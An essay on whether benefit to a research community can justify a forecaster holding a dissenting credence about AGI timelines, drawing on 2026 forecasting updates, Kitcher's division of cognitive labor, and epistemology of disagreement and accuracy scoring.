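# Whether benefit to the group can justify holding firm in a dissenting forecast of AGI

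## The question a dissenting forecaster faces

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people can, or better. Nobody knows when it will arrive. The fairly small community of forecasters working on the question consists of research groups, survey panels, bloggers and staff at AI companies. They read one another closely, which creates a problem for any member whose forecast is far from the others. Her colleagues know about as much as she does, so their disagreement is some evidence that she has made a mistake. But the community may be more likely to find the truth if she holds firm, because someone then keeps developing and defending the view that everyone else has dropped. Does that benefit to the group give her a reason to believe her own forecast, or only a reason to work on it, reason from it and argue for it?

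### What an AGI timeline measures

An AGI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a specified level of general AI arrives. People tend to quote a timeline as a single year, which leaves out most of the distribution. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario for the arrival of superhuman AI. In November 2025 they added a note to prevent misreadings, saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year but their medians were somewhat later. The two are consistent. For example, someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance and 2028 a 15% chance, and spreads the rest thinly over the next three decades, has 2027 as her most likely year and a median in the 2030s.

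The "specified level" matters as much as the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists some of the events people mean when they talk about timelines, including the development of a system with particular capabilities, the moment when humans drop out of AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and the death of everyone. Two people who agree on when each event will happen can still give years far apart if they are dating different events.

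The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, handles this by naming its milestones. The earliest is the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is a higher bar. Roughly, a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. The next milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Forecasters disagree about how long the step from SAR to TED-AI would take.

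### How far apart forecasters stood in late 2026

On 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sharply shortened the group's forecasts. All the authors now thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the author with the shortest timeline, had put the chance of SAR before 2029 at only 50%.

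METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced them most. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had looked at internal evidence from the AI company Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model, the most aggressive one, a figure that high by November had less than a 4% chance. When they conditioned the model on the new figure, the median date for SAR was February 2027. Simpler methods gave later dates. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement put SAR in July or September 2027, and extending the speed-ups that staff report for their own work put it in mid-2028.

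The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events), gives a far longer timeline. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel's median expert gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047. People often quote these years without mentioning that they assume AGI arrives before 2100. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median falls between those years.

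The panel and the AI Futures Project forecast different events. For the panel, AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel's forecast is for the date by which most panellists agree that such a system exists, which could be later than the system's arrival. The panellists answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, six months before METR's assessment, so some may well have changed their forecasts since.

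Still, differing definitions can hardly explain the whole gap. On ability alone, TED-AI is if anything the harder target, since it has to beat top experts rather than match the 90th percentile. Lifland and colleagues gave it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028. The median expert on the panel gave an easier standard of ability a 25% chance of being met by 2039, assuming AGI arrives this century.

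Some people have also argued for the longer view since November. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the blogger Karthik Tadepalli (2026) describes writing an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings and then growing uneasy with it. One of Tadepalli's objections is that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines usually dispute the next step, from SAR to TED-AI, because they expect it to wait on data from fields outside AI, and METR's evidence does not cover that step.

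Other objections concern the acceleration itself. Anthropic had probably given its researchers more computing power for experiments than the old trend would suggest, which would explain part of the speed-up without any help from AI. Tadepalli also thinks staff overstate how much AI helps them, and calculates that if it made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount to use frontier AI instead of an older model, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times under the same assumptions. These doubts are more relevant to a disagreement about SAR, because someone could accept everything Tadepalli says about the step to TED-AI and still expect automated researchers next year.

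Mowshowitz was between the camps, putting the chance of SAR in 2027 at "under 50%", though not far under. All of these people were reading the same public document, from which Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of what the evaluators saw also had several plausible interpretations.

### The dissenter and her four peers

In the philosophy of disagreement, a credence is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1, and an epistemic peer is someone about as well informed and reliable as oneself on the question. A forecaster who learns that a peer disagrees can conciliate, by moving their credence towards the peer's, or hold firm, by keeping their view. Holding firm can mean keeping a belief, a line of work or a public position, and an argument for keeping one of these may not support keeping the others.

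In AGI forecasting, it is hard to identify anyone's peers. Nobody has a track record on the arrival of AGI, and track records on nearer-term questions rank forecasters in an order that might surprise them. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. These results are a reason to be wary of the panel's dates of 2047 and 2050.

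A long AGI timeline need not rest on a forecast of slow progress in the short run. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, points out that a forecaster can expect benchmark scores to climb quickly and still think they reveal little about how close human-level AI is. It describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, who has argued publicly for timelines of several decades. Good scores on benchmark forecasts therefore would not settle which of them is more reliable about AGI.

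A made-up case sets these complications aside. The event is that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers arrives before 2029, with "replace" understood as in the definition of SAR. A forecaster has done her own analysis, perhaps along the lines of Tadepalli's doubts about the speed-up, and it gives the event a 15% chance. She then learns that four colleagues, all of them her epistemic peers, each give it 60%. If she counts all five opinions equally, her own included, she gets

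(0.15 + 4 × 0.60) / 5 = 2.55 / 5 = 0.51

or 51%. The exact method of averaging matters little here. Many forecasters prefer to average the logarithms of the odds, and that gives 49%. Either way she has gone from thinking the event unlikely to thinking it about as likely as not, and she has done so without finding a single error in her analysis.

The 15% is her own impression, the credence her analysis supports before she counts the opinions of others. If she conciliates by equal weighting, the 51% is her all-things-considered credence, which she holds after counting them. Both can be sincere, but they are answers to different questions, and a good deal of confusion about timelines comes from people giving one when their listeners wanted the other.

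The dissenter could as easily have shorter timelines than her peers. If her own analysis gave 60% and her four peers each gave 15%, equal weighting would take her down to 24%. Whether short or long timelines count as dissent depends on the group. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes how many people in AI safety and neighbouring communities have come to share the expectation that AI will soon automate AI research and that superintelligence will quickly follow. Among them, Tadepalli is a dissenter on the long side. On the expert panel, Kokotajlo would be a dissenter on the short side, though the same credences are unremarkable at the AI Futures Project.

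### What deference hides

Forecasters do take their timelines from one another, and an older survey gives some evidence of how much. Sam Clarke ran it in October 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites popular with people who worry about AI risk. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports that 91 users responded, ranking the three people they deferred to most on the subject. The two most common answers were the respondents themselves, meaning their own independent impression, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her work on forecasting AI. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, well ahead of everyone else. The broad picture stayed the same when Clarke and McCaffary gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third.

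The sample was self-selected and is now four years old. Clarke and McCaffary themselves raise a more interesting weakness, which is that the line between deferring and having an independent impression is vague. Respondents may have differed on how much of an argument someone must check before the conclusion is her own. One reader of the results suspected that people had a motive to count their views as independent, since having an "inside view" carries some prestige. The named authorities were also not independent of one another. Clarke and McCaffary put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in a single cluster because they judged that the three relied on similar assumptions or arguments.

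Deference of this kind can make a group look better informed than it is. Suppose that three of the dissenter's four peers never analysed the question and simply took their 60% from the fourth. She sees four opinions against hers, but there are only two analyses, and weighting those equally gives 37.5% rather than the 51% she had arrived at. She couldn't discover this from the forecasts alone. New evidence can mislead in the same way. In November 2026, Cotra calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. If twenty people shortened their timelines after reading this, a poll would show twenty updates based on one piece of reasoning. The dissenter adds to the problem if she moves to 51% and reports only that, because the next person to poll the group will find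 five forecasts above 50% and no record of the analysis that produced 15%. So a group has reason to value members who resist, apart from what they contribute to the division of research effort. But she may not have to *believe* the 15% for the group to benefit, since it might be enough for her to keep reporting it.

### Three things she might keep

After seeing four forecasts of 60, the dissenter can decide separately whether to keep her credence, whether to continue her research, and whether to keep arguing her case in public.

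Most philosophical writing on disagreement is about credence, which in her case means whether to stay at 15%, go to 51% or settle somewhere between. A stranger question is whether the group's interest counts in favour of 15% if her colleagues would be more likely to reach the truth with her there. That benefit is not evidence about AI, since her staying at 15% makes the replacement of human researchers before 2029 neither more nor less likely. Anyone who thinks the benefit supports the belief therefore has to explain how a reason can bear on what to believe without bearing on whether the belief is true.

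Her research is easier to separate from her opinion. She could move to 51% and still spend the next year improving the analysis that gave 15%. For that year she might take its conclusion as a working premise, which philosophers call acceptance, as distinct from belief. People regularly pursue ideas they think are improbable, often without anyone objecting. She still has to decide whether the benefit to the group justifies spending the year this way when her own best guess is that the analysis has missed something, and how improbable the idea can get before she should work on something else.

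She also has to decide what to tell other people in her essays, her talks and the timelines she gives in surveys. An analysis that nobody hears about does the group no good, and colleagues may listen more closely to a committed advocate than to someone who first admits that she doesn't believe her own conclusion. But a reader who sees "15%" under her name will assume that she believes it. If she believes 51%, may she still argue for 15%, and how much must she disclose to her readers?

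## The argument that communities need members who hold firm

If the dissenter moves from 15% to 51%, her group loses the only member who thought the event unlikely. Several philosophers think a loss like this matters enough to affect what she may believe. Put as strongly as possible, the argument goes like this:

1. On a hard question with unsettled evidence, a group is more likely to reach the truth if some members go on developing and defending a minority view.
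2. People develop and defend a view properly only while they believe it.
3. The dissenter's own analysis gave her good reason to believe her forecast before she learned that her peers disagreed.
4. She can reasonably expect her group to be one that would benefit.
5. So the group gains if she goes on believing her forecast.
6. If a belief was reasonable before the disagreement came to light, and the group's search for the truth gains from a member's keeping it, she may rationally keep it.
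7. So she may rationally go on believing her forecast.

Premise 6 is the step from "the group gains" to "the member may believe". The gain is the community value of her holding firm, meaning how much it contributes to the group's chance of finding the truth. Someone could accept everything before Premise 6 and still reject the conclusion. Premise 2 matters nearly as much, because without it the group might get all it needs from a member who keeps working on her forecast but no longer believes it.

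### Phlogiston and the philosopher-monarch

The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave the best-known defence of the idea that groups need minority views in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). In 1774 almost every chemist in Europe believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, but by 1804 Antoine-Laurent Lavoisier's new chemistry had replaced that theory. Kitcher imagines that just before noon on 23 April 1787 the evidence supported phlogiston to degree 0.51 and Lavoisier's theory to degree 0.49, and that Lavoisier then did an experiment that swapped the figures. If every chemist follows the evidence, the whole profession changes sides as soon as the news gets round. No individual has made a mistake, but a tiny shift in the evidence has left nobody to check whether the experiment was misleading.

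Kitcher imagines a philosopher-monarch who can see how good each theory is, can tell every scientist what to work on, and wants the community to end up with the truth. With the theories so close, he thinks, this ruler would prefer some chemists to be a little less clear-headed about the evidence, so that both theories kept their supporters for longer. One of his real cases is Joseph Priestley, who defended phlogiston for longer than was probably reasonable, which Kitcher thinks was no bad thing for chemistry. Another is the geologist Alexander du Toit, who kept developing the theory of continental drift even though geophysicists in the 1920s and 1930s seemed to have shown that no available force could move the continents. Priestley was wrong and du Toit was right, but neither could have worked that out from the number of people who disagreed with him.

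No monarch runs science, so Kitcher restates the problem in terms of what scientists themselves want. A scientist's personal epistemic intention is to reach some goal of inquiry herself, such as having as many true beliefs as possible. Her impersonal epistemic intention is for her community, including its future members, to reach that goal. The dissenter's personal intention might be to have the most accurate credence she can get this year, and her impersonal intention might be for the field to eventually work out when AGI will arrive.

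These can conflict. He writes that a scientist who puts the community's goal first should agree in advance that some members may have to "pursue (or even believe)" an inferior theory, and that she may be one of them. The words in brackets extend the claim from what scientists work on to what they believe, and he gives no separate argument for them. In a footnote to the same sentence, he describes altruistic scientists only as prepared to pursue theories they regard as inferior. It would be odd to believe a theory while regarding it as inferior to its rival.

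### When a split workforce does better

Kitcher's main worked example is about choosing a method, because the algebra is easier for methods than for theories. A community of chemists wants to know the structure of a very important molecule. Each chemist has a better chance of finding it with X-ray crystallography than by guessing with tinker-toy models, so they all choose crystallography, and in Kitcher's story they still haven't found the structure.

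He gives each method a return function, which is the probability that the method succeeds when n people use it. In one version this is

p(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the chance of success with unlimited workers and k measures how quickly the method responds to extra ones. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so the community's chance is the sum of the two functions. With N workers in all and n of them on the better method, the sum is largest when shifting a little more effort either way would gain nothing. That happens at

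n = (kN + ln p1 − ln p2) / 2k

Suppose there are 20 workers, k is 0.1, p1 is 0.6 and p2 is 0.3. The optimum is

(2 + ln 0.6 − ln 0.3) / 0.2 = 2.693 / 0.2 ≈ 13.5

workers on the better method. With 13 people there and 7 on the worse one, the probability of success is

0.6(1 − e^(−1.3)) + 0.3(1 − e^(−0.7)) ≈ 0.4365 + 0.1510 = 0.5875

If all 20 people choose the better method, the community's chance of success is only 0.519. The twentieth person to join the better method adds less than 0.009 to that chance, while the first person to work on the worse method adds nearly 0.029.

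Not every group needs a dissenter. With the same figures and only five people, the size of the forecaster's group, the community does best if all five use the better method. Its chance is then 0.236, and it drops to 0.226 if one of them switches to the worse method. A single defector improves the odds only if the group has at least eight people. Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until enough people use them. If each method needs eight people to reach its full chance of 0.6 or 0.3, then on his formula one person out of 20 using the worse method adds only about 0.013, while eight would add 0.3. In such cases, someone who holds firm alone may do her group very little good unless others join her.

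The model assigns workers to methods without requiring anyone to think that the worse method is better, as Kitcher's next step shows. He replaces the high-minded chemists with ambitious ones who all want the same prize. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize, so the worse method attracts people because it is less crowded. With the figures above, 18 ambitious chemists would settle on the better method and 2 on the worse. The community's chance of success would rise from 0.519 to 0.555, even though the two who switched would still agree with everyone else that their method is worse.

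### Answers that nobody can recognise

When he returns to theories, Kitcher supposes that one of two rivals is true and gives them probabilities q1 and q2. If everyone works on the likelier theory, the community gains u1 if it is true and loses u1 if it is false. If both theories get enough workers, the community gains a smaller amount, u2, provided that the true theory overcomes its current difficulties, which it does with probability p. Splitting the workforce is better when

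p × u2 > (q1 − q2) × u1

For the forecasters, the rival theories are "before 2029" and "not before 2029". If p is 0.7 and u2 is half of u1, the left side is 0.35 times u1. At the peers' 60%, the gap between the rivals is 0.2, and the group does better by splitting. If the peers were at 90%, the gap would be 0.8 and the group would do worse by splitting, so dissent is worth most to a group that has good reason to be undecided.

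Each model depends on an assumption that suits chemistry much better than forecasting. In the story of the molecule, Kitcher assumes that people can tell whether an answer is correct once they have it. In the version about theories, he assumes that only a true theory can overcome all its difficulties. He calls this second assumption very optimistic, and admits in a footnote that ingenuity can keep a false theory looking plausible.

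A forecaster who has the right analysis in 2026 can't show her colleagues anything comparable to a correct model of a molecule. Anyone whose timeline runs into trouble can usually change a parameter. Even the outcome won't settle who reasoned better. If no AI able to replace the best human researchers arrives before 2029, the dissenter will have given 85% to what happened and her peers 40%, which favours her analysis by only about two to one. Colleagues can recognise a mistake in a particular step sooner, such as an error in estimating how much of a company's acceleration comes from AI and how much from extra computing power. So if her dissent benefits the community before 2029, it probably does so mostly by exposing such mistakes.

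### What a dispute over fossils produced

De Cruz and De Smedt (2013), in *The value of epistemic disagreement in scientific practice*, looked for such benefits in a real dispute. In 2003 excavators on the Indonesian island of Flores found the bones of very small people. The most complete skeleton belonged to an adult about 1.06 metres tall, with a brain of around 400 cubic centimetres, slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. The excavators announced a new species, *Homo floresiensis*, whose ancestors had shrunk while isolated on the island. Other researchers thought the bones came from modern humans with a growth disorder. The two sides were still arguing in 2013.

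By then, according to De Cruz and De Smedt, the disagreement had produced new evidence, because each side was trying to convince the other. For example, critics of the new species argued that a thyroid disorder could explain the primitive-looking wrist bones. Its defenders then compared the skeletons with those of people who had the disorder, and reported that neither skull size nor leg and foot proportions matched.

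The dispute also led researchers to re-examine existing evidence and assumptions. Critics had said that the brain was too small to result from ordinary dwarfing on an island. Other researchers responded by studying dwarf hippopotamuses, and found that the relation between brain and body size was more complicated than the critics had assumed. The third benefit was protection against confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits one's existing beliefs. Defenders of the new species had not considered that disease might produce a primitive-looking wrist until their opponents suggested it. The opponents had overlooked how much brain shape varies among people with microcephaly (an abnormally small head).

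De Cruz and De Smedt think these benefits give a researcher, on the face of it, a good reason to hold firm, and that she would get far less of them by deferring to her peers or suspending judgement. The case shows that a live dispute can be productive, but it is weaker evidence that the researchers' beliefs made it productive. The study has no comparison group of people who argued just as hard while privately undecided. Also, palaeontologists and archaeologists mostly favoured a new species, while people with clinical or genetic training mostly favoured a disorder, so some of the benefit may have come from the two sides' different expertise rather than their beliefs.

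### Whether the work alone would be enough

Kitcher resists the natural reply that only pursuit, meaning effort spent developing and testing a view, needs to vary. On this reply, every chemist could believe the better-supported theory while some of them worked on the other one. Kitcher says that if a person ought to believe the better-supported theory, that is presumably because she is aiming at true beliefs. But then she ought to work on that theory too, since working on one that is probably false is likely to lead to more falsehoods. Working on ideas she considers inferior begins to look rational only when we think of her as a member of a community.

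This is a problem for a solitary truth-seeker who wants to justify spending her time on an unlikely theory, but it gives no reason to think that beliefs have to vary. The dissenting forecaster already belongs to a community. The person Kitcher ends up describing works on ideas she still considers inferior, like a forecaster who believes the probability is 51% but spends her year on the analysis that gave 15%. Even the point about solitary truth-seekers is doubtful, because testing a probably false analysis may reveal exactly where it goes wrong.

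Magnus (2014), in *Science and Rationality for One and All*, considers scientists whose research presupposes some claim and others whose research presupposes its denial, and asks whether all of them could stay agnostic. He gives two reasons for wanting them to believe what their research presupposes as well as do the research. One is the worry that agnostics won't pursue their research vigorously enough. In the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, for instance, he finds it plausible that believers would look harder and more ingeniously, and that it would help to have convinced sceptics examine any alleged signal.

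His other worry is that the scientist would be agnostic in name only. A scientist whose equipment, staff and daily decisions all presuppose a claim may never need to act on any other assumption, and always acting as if a claim were true is arguably the same as believing it. Magnus grants that people might contest both reasons, but he accepts the conclusion without further argument and turns to a different case for disagreement, based on the consequences of different errors.

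The worry about vigour is a psychological claim that may well be true of forecasters. The worry about "agnosticism in name only" fits a laboratory better than it fits forecasting. A forecaster has to plan her career, save for retirement and perhaps make bets, and in all of these she can act on a credence other than the one she defends at work. Suppose someone offers her a ticket that pays $100 if no AI able to replace the best researchers arrives before 2029. The ticket is worth $85 to someone who thinks there is a 15% chance that such an AI will arrive by then, and $49 to someone who thinks the chance is 51%. If she argues for 15% at work but wouldn't pay $70 for the ticket, she probably doesn't believe 15%.

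### Semmelweis and the step to belief

In *The Epistemic Value of Deep Disagreements*, Lougheed (2018) considers a researcher who reasonably believes something and then learns that her peers disagree. In his Benefits to Inquiry Argument, he argues that she is rational to keep believing it if she reasonably expects that doing so will benefit inquiry in the future.

Lougheed's main example is the nineteenth-century physician Ignaz Semmelweis. Childbed fever was contributing to death rates of over 20% among women in maternity care. Semmelweis noticed a connection between the fever and medical students who examined corpses before deliveries, and ordered them to wash their hands in chlorinated lime. Cases in his division fell to 1.27%, but most of the profession still rejected his ideas. Lougheed argues that if Semmelweis had conciliated, moving his view toward that of his colleagues, he would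 have lost most of his confidence and probably wouldn't have written his book or defended his ideas so vigorously.

Lougheed argues that we know only in hindsight that Semmelweis read the evidence correctly, and that at the time Semmelweis had no independent way to tell that he was right and his critics were wrong. That is a fair reply to the claim that reading the evidence correctly was enough to entitle him to his belief, but the example has other weaknesses. Handwashing took little effort and women were dying, so a doctor who thought it only 20% likely to work would have had ample reason to insist on it and publish the results. Semmelweis could have moved a long way toward his critics' view and still done much of what made him valuable. Lougheed also says that the benefits came because Semmelweis turned out to be right, and he mentions Galileo and Darwin, who were right too. Doctors and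 astronomers who held firm and were wrong seldom make it into such lists, so we can't use the lists to estimate how often holding firm benefits the group.

Lougheed cites more systematic evidence from Scott Page, in whose models diverse groups of problem-solvers outperform uniform groups of more capable ones under certain conditions. One condition is that whenever some members get stuck on a solution that isn't the best, another member can improve on it. A group whose members search for solutions in different ways can meet this condition even if they all have the same credence.

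The argument applies only to research, and nobody may use it to defend a belief that lacked good support to begin with. So the dissenter couldn't lower her forecast from 15% to 2% on the grounds that a more extreme opponent would be more useful to her colleagues.

Lougheed's argument depends on the claim that a researcher who reasonably expects the benefits is rational to hold firm, but he mostly assumes this and argues instead that researchers often can expect them. He considers the objection that future benefits are practical reasons and so can't make a belief epistemically rational. He replies that some epistemic reasons are synchronic, bearing on what to believe right now, and others are diachronic, bearing on the success of inquiry over time. On his view, rationality as a whole takes account of both, though he expects controversy over how to weigh them. This doesn't settle the forecaster's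 main difficulty, which is whether a concern for how inquiry goes over the next three years supports a credence of 15% or only a three-year research plan.

It is also unclear whether she can expect the benefits. *Elgin's Community-Oriented Steadfastness* (2021), which defends a version of the argument by the philosopher Catherine Elgin, treats this as the strongest of seven objections. To know that holding firm will help, a researcher would have to foresee its effects on herself, the people she argues with and everyone they influence. The paper suggests replying that no real person could meet this standard, so it can't be a condition of holding firm. It may be better to ask which general rules about holding firm would serve communities best if most people followed them. Elgin herself avoids premise 6 as it stands because she thinks people can't choose their beliefs, so she makes her argument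 about acceptance instead.

A general rule would still need to account for how many people hold each view. A dissenter who defends long timelines could be very valuable to a group of forecasters who expect automated AI researchers next year, but add almost nothing to the field as a whole, where plenty of people already defend that view.

### Two norms at once

*The puzzle of scientific disagreement* (Cocchiaro and Trpin, 2025) is about a conflict between two views. Epistemologists tend to say that scientists should conciliate when a peer disagrees, while philosophers of science tend to say that scientists may hold firm and that science is often better for it. Cocchiaro and Trpin think that neither side can simply win. Their running example is a public disagreement from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic between Neil Ferguson of Imperial College and Johan Giesecke, an adviser to Sweden's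 public health agency. They disagreed about how deadly the virus was and whether severe restrictions would make much difference to the number of deaths in the long run.

Cocchiaro and Trpin consider several reasons why the two men might not have needed to conciliate, and reject them all. Ferguson and Giesecke count as peers on any definition that real people could satisfy. The early data may have permitted both opinions, but at least one of the men was still inaccurate, and the disagreement was evidence of that for each of them. It would be dogmatic for either to treat the disagreement as proof that the other was less reliable. Ferguson said that most epidemiologists agreed with him, but he was probably counting the ones he knew, and they may not have reached their opinions independently. Yet Cocchiaro and Trpin also see a reason to hold firm, since the dispute may have encouraged different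 lines of research and helped to get two public health strategies tested in practice.

Cocchiaro and Trpin take a pluralist view, in which the norms of holding firm and conciliating apply at once and circumstances affect which has more weight. The case for holding firm is stronger when people expect more evidence or when the group needs to keep several hypotheses under consideration. Conciliation is usually better when the facts are settled and little new evidence is likely. Urgency complicates the choice because people may have to act before they can resolve the disagreement. Values such as caution also influence what scientists do, but Cocchiaro and Trpin leave open whether such values ever make holding firm epistemically rational.

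AGI forecasters can expect much more evidence before 2029, which counts in favour of holding firm, but some of their readers are making decisions now. Cocchiaro and Trpin cite research finding that stricter measures would have significantly reduced the pandemic's harm to people in Sweden. A mistaken dissenter who persuades people to put off preparing for AGI could also do serious harm.

The pluralist answer is less clear about whether a person who holds firm is rational. In one passage Cocchiaro and Trpin suggest that steadfast scientists may be epistemically at fault as individuals but excusable because of what they do for the group. Later they say that Ferguson and Giesecke may very well have been epistemically rational. If the dissenter is only excusable, her 15% forecast is still irrational. The prospect of more evidence doesn't obviously justify her forecast either, because it bears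 more on when to stop investigating than on what to believe in the meantime.

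## Whether benefit to others can be a reason to believe

According to premise 6 of the argument for holding firm, a member of the group may hold firm if doing so benefits the group. The standard objection is that such a benefit, however large, is the wrong kind of reason for a belief. It may be a good reason for the dissenter's colleagues to hope that she goes on believing her 15% forecast, but it isn't evidence about whether AI able to replace the best human researchers will arrive before 2029.

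David Christensen, a philosopher known for defending conciliation, made this objection in 2007. In a passage that Magnus quotes, Christensen finds it plausible that knowledge advances best when people explore and defend a variety of answers. He adds that human psychology may make this easier for very confident investigators, and that some inquiry might go best if they had "irrationally high levels of confidence" in their pet hypotheses. So he is prepared to accept something like premises 1 and 2, but he denies that any of this makes the confidence rational.

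In *Epistemic Consequentialism as a Metatheory of Inquiry*, Andersen and Kappel distinguish evaluating a belief by its support from evaluating it by its outcomes. In these terms, Christensen thinks a belief with excellent outcomes can still be irrational if its support is poor. Lougheed would disagree, because he thinks a belief's overall rationality also depends on how inquiry goes over time. Pointing out that the benefit isn't evidence won't settle the disagreement, because his argument doesn't assume that it is.

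### Bribes paid in true beliefs

Philosophers who side with Christensen usually argue from cases in which somebody stands to gain from a belief. In *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, Berker (2013) gives a version of an influential case devised by Roderick Firth. After long and careful thought, a scientist has concluded that God doesn't exist. Her only chance of a research grant is from a religious organisation that funds only believers, and she is too bad a liar to convince its review board unless she really believes. The grant would enable her to gain many true beliefs about important matters and correct many false ones. Berker expects most of us to agree that it still wouldn't be epistemically rational for her to believe in God on this basis.

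The scientist's bribe consists of true beliefs, so her reward is just as epistemic as the group's progress towards the truth, yet it doesn't seem to give her a reason to believe. If the organisation were offering her money to spend, a defender of premise 6 could reply that her benefit is practical and the group's is epistemic.

Berker uses the case to illustrate a general principle he calls the separateness of propositions. Critics of utilitarianism complain that it ignores the separateness of persons, because it can allow one person to suffer for larger gains to others. Berker makes the same complaint about sacrificing accuracy on one proposition to gain accuracy on others. He grants that the complaint is open to some argument in ethics, since everyone accepts at least a few trade-offs between people, but he thinks it isn't open to any when we evaluate a belief.

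The dissenter might say her case is different because the scientist gives up accuracy about God to learn about other things, whereas the forecasters would learn more about when AGI will arrive, the very question her belief is about. Berker rejects this in a footnote, where he says it is also irrelevant whether believing something now leads to greater accuracy about the same thing later. That seems right, because if the grant were for ten years of research into whether God exists, the scientist would have no better grounds for believing in God at the start.

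She might also say that she is only keeping a belief, not acquiring one, and that Lougheed's argument applies only to beliefs that people already had good reason to hold. But suppose the scientist used to believe in God for good reasons, has just learned something that undermines them, and will lose her grant if she changes her mind. Keeping the belief for the sake of the grant looks no more rational than acquiring it for the grant would have been, because having had good reasons before doesn't make the grant a good reason now.

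Another reply is that rationality depends only on how accurate a person's beliefs are at the time, and the scientist's new true beliefs would come later. The philosopher Carrie Jenkins has a case that avoids this reply. A goddess offers someone a great many true beliefs if he believes one falsehood, and she can deliver them the moment he does. Believing the falsehood still seems irrational.

Jenkins compares this to a crossword. Suppose the goddess will help with every other clue if the solver enters a word at 4 across without any reason to think it correct. Accepting would fill most of the grid correctly, but it would be a bad way to answer 4 across, because the point of entering a word there is to get that answer right. If the solver were working with friends, they might be very grateful, but she would still have had no reason to think her answer correct.

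### What holding 15% costs in accuracy

These cases are mostly about outright belief, but the dissenter has a credence, and credences can be inaccurate by degrees. Forecasters often measure this inaccuracy with the Brier score, a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the credence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If the dissenter stays at 15%, her penalty will be 0.85² = 0.7225 if the AI arrives before 2029 and 0.15² = 0.0225 if it doesn't. If she moves to 51%, the penalties will be 0.2401 and 0.2601 respectively.

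Suppose her evidence, including what she knows of her colleagues' forecasts, supports 51%. Her expected penalties are then

at 51%: 0.51 × 0.2401 + 0.49 × 0.2601 ≈ 0.250

at 15%: 0.51 × 0.7225 + 0.49 × 0.0225 ≈ 0.380

So she should expect holding firm to cost her about 0.130. To see where this comes from, let p be the probability that the evidence supports and x the credence she holds. The expected penalty is

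p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p − 2px + x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is the same whatever credence she chooses, and she can't reduce it without more evidence. The term (x − p)² is the penalty for departing from the evidence, which in her case is (0.51 − 0.15)² = 0.36² = 0.1296.

The penalty is the square of the gap between her forecast and the probability the evidence supports, so a small gap brings a very small penalty. If she moved only halfway, to 33%, the penalty would be 0.0324, a quarter of what it would be at 15%. At 46% it would be just 0.0025. These figures assume that the evidence supports 51%. If it still supports 15% after she has heard from her colleagues, moving to 51% would bring a penalty of 0.1296, and she doesn't need any benefit to the group to justify staying where she is. The argument from community value matters only if the evidence favours a figure other than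 15%.

The Brier score can't by itself show that the trade is irrational, as a case from the philosopher Hilary Greaves makes clear. Emily can see a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse nearby, and they can read her mind. If she is certain that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten will come outside with a probability of 50%. If she gives it no credence at all, all ten will certainly come out. (For credences in between, the probability varies smoothly.)

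If Emily believes her eyes, her penalty for the child on the grass is 0. Her best credence for each of the other ten is 50%, which carries a penalty of 0.25 each, so her total is 2.5. If she denies that the child is there, her penalty for that is 1, but she can be certain and correct about the other ten, so her total is 1. She is therefore most accurate overall if she disbelieves what she can plainly see. Anyone who thinks that rational credences are the ones that minimise total inaccuracy has to accept that this is rational or explain why it doesn't follow. If it is irrational for Emily to be wrong about one child in order to be right about ten, it is hard to see why it would be rational for the dissenter to be wrong herself in order to make her colleagues more accurate.

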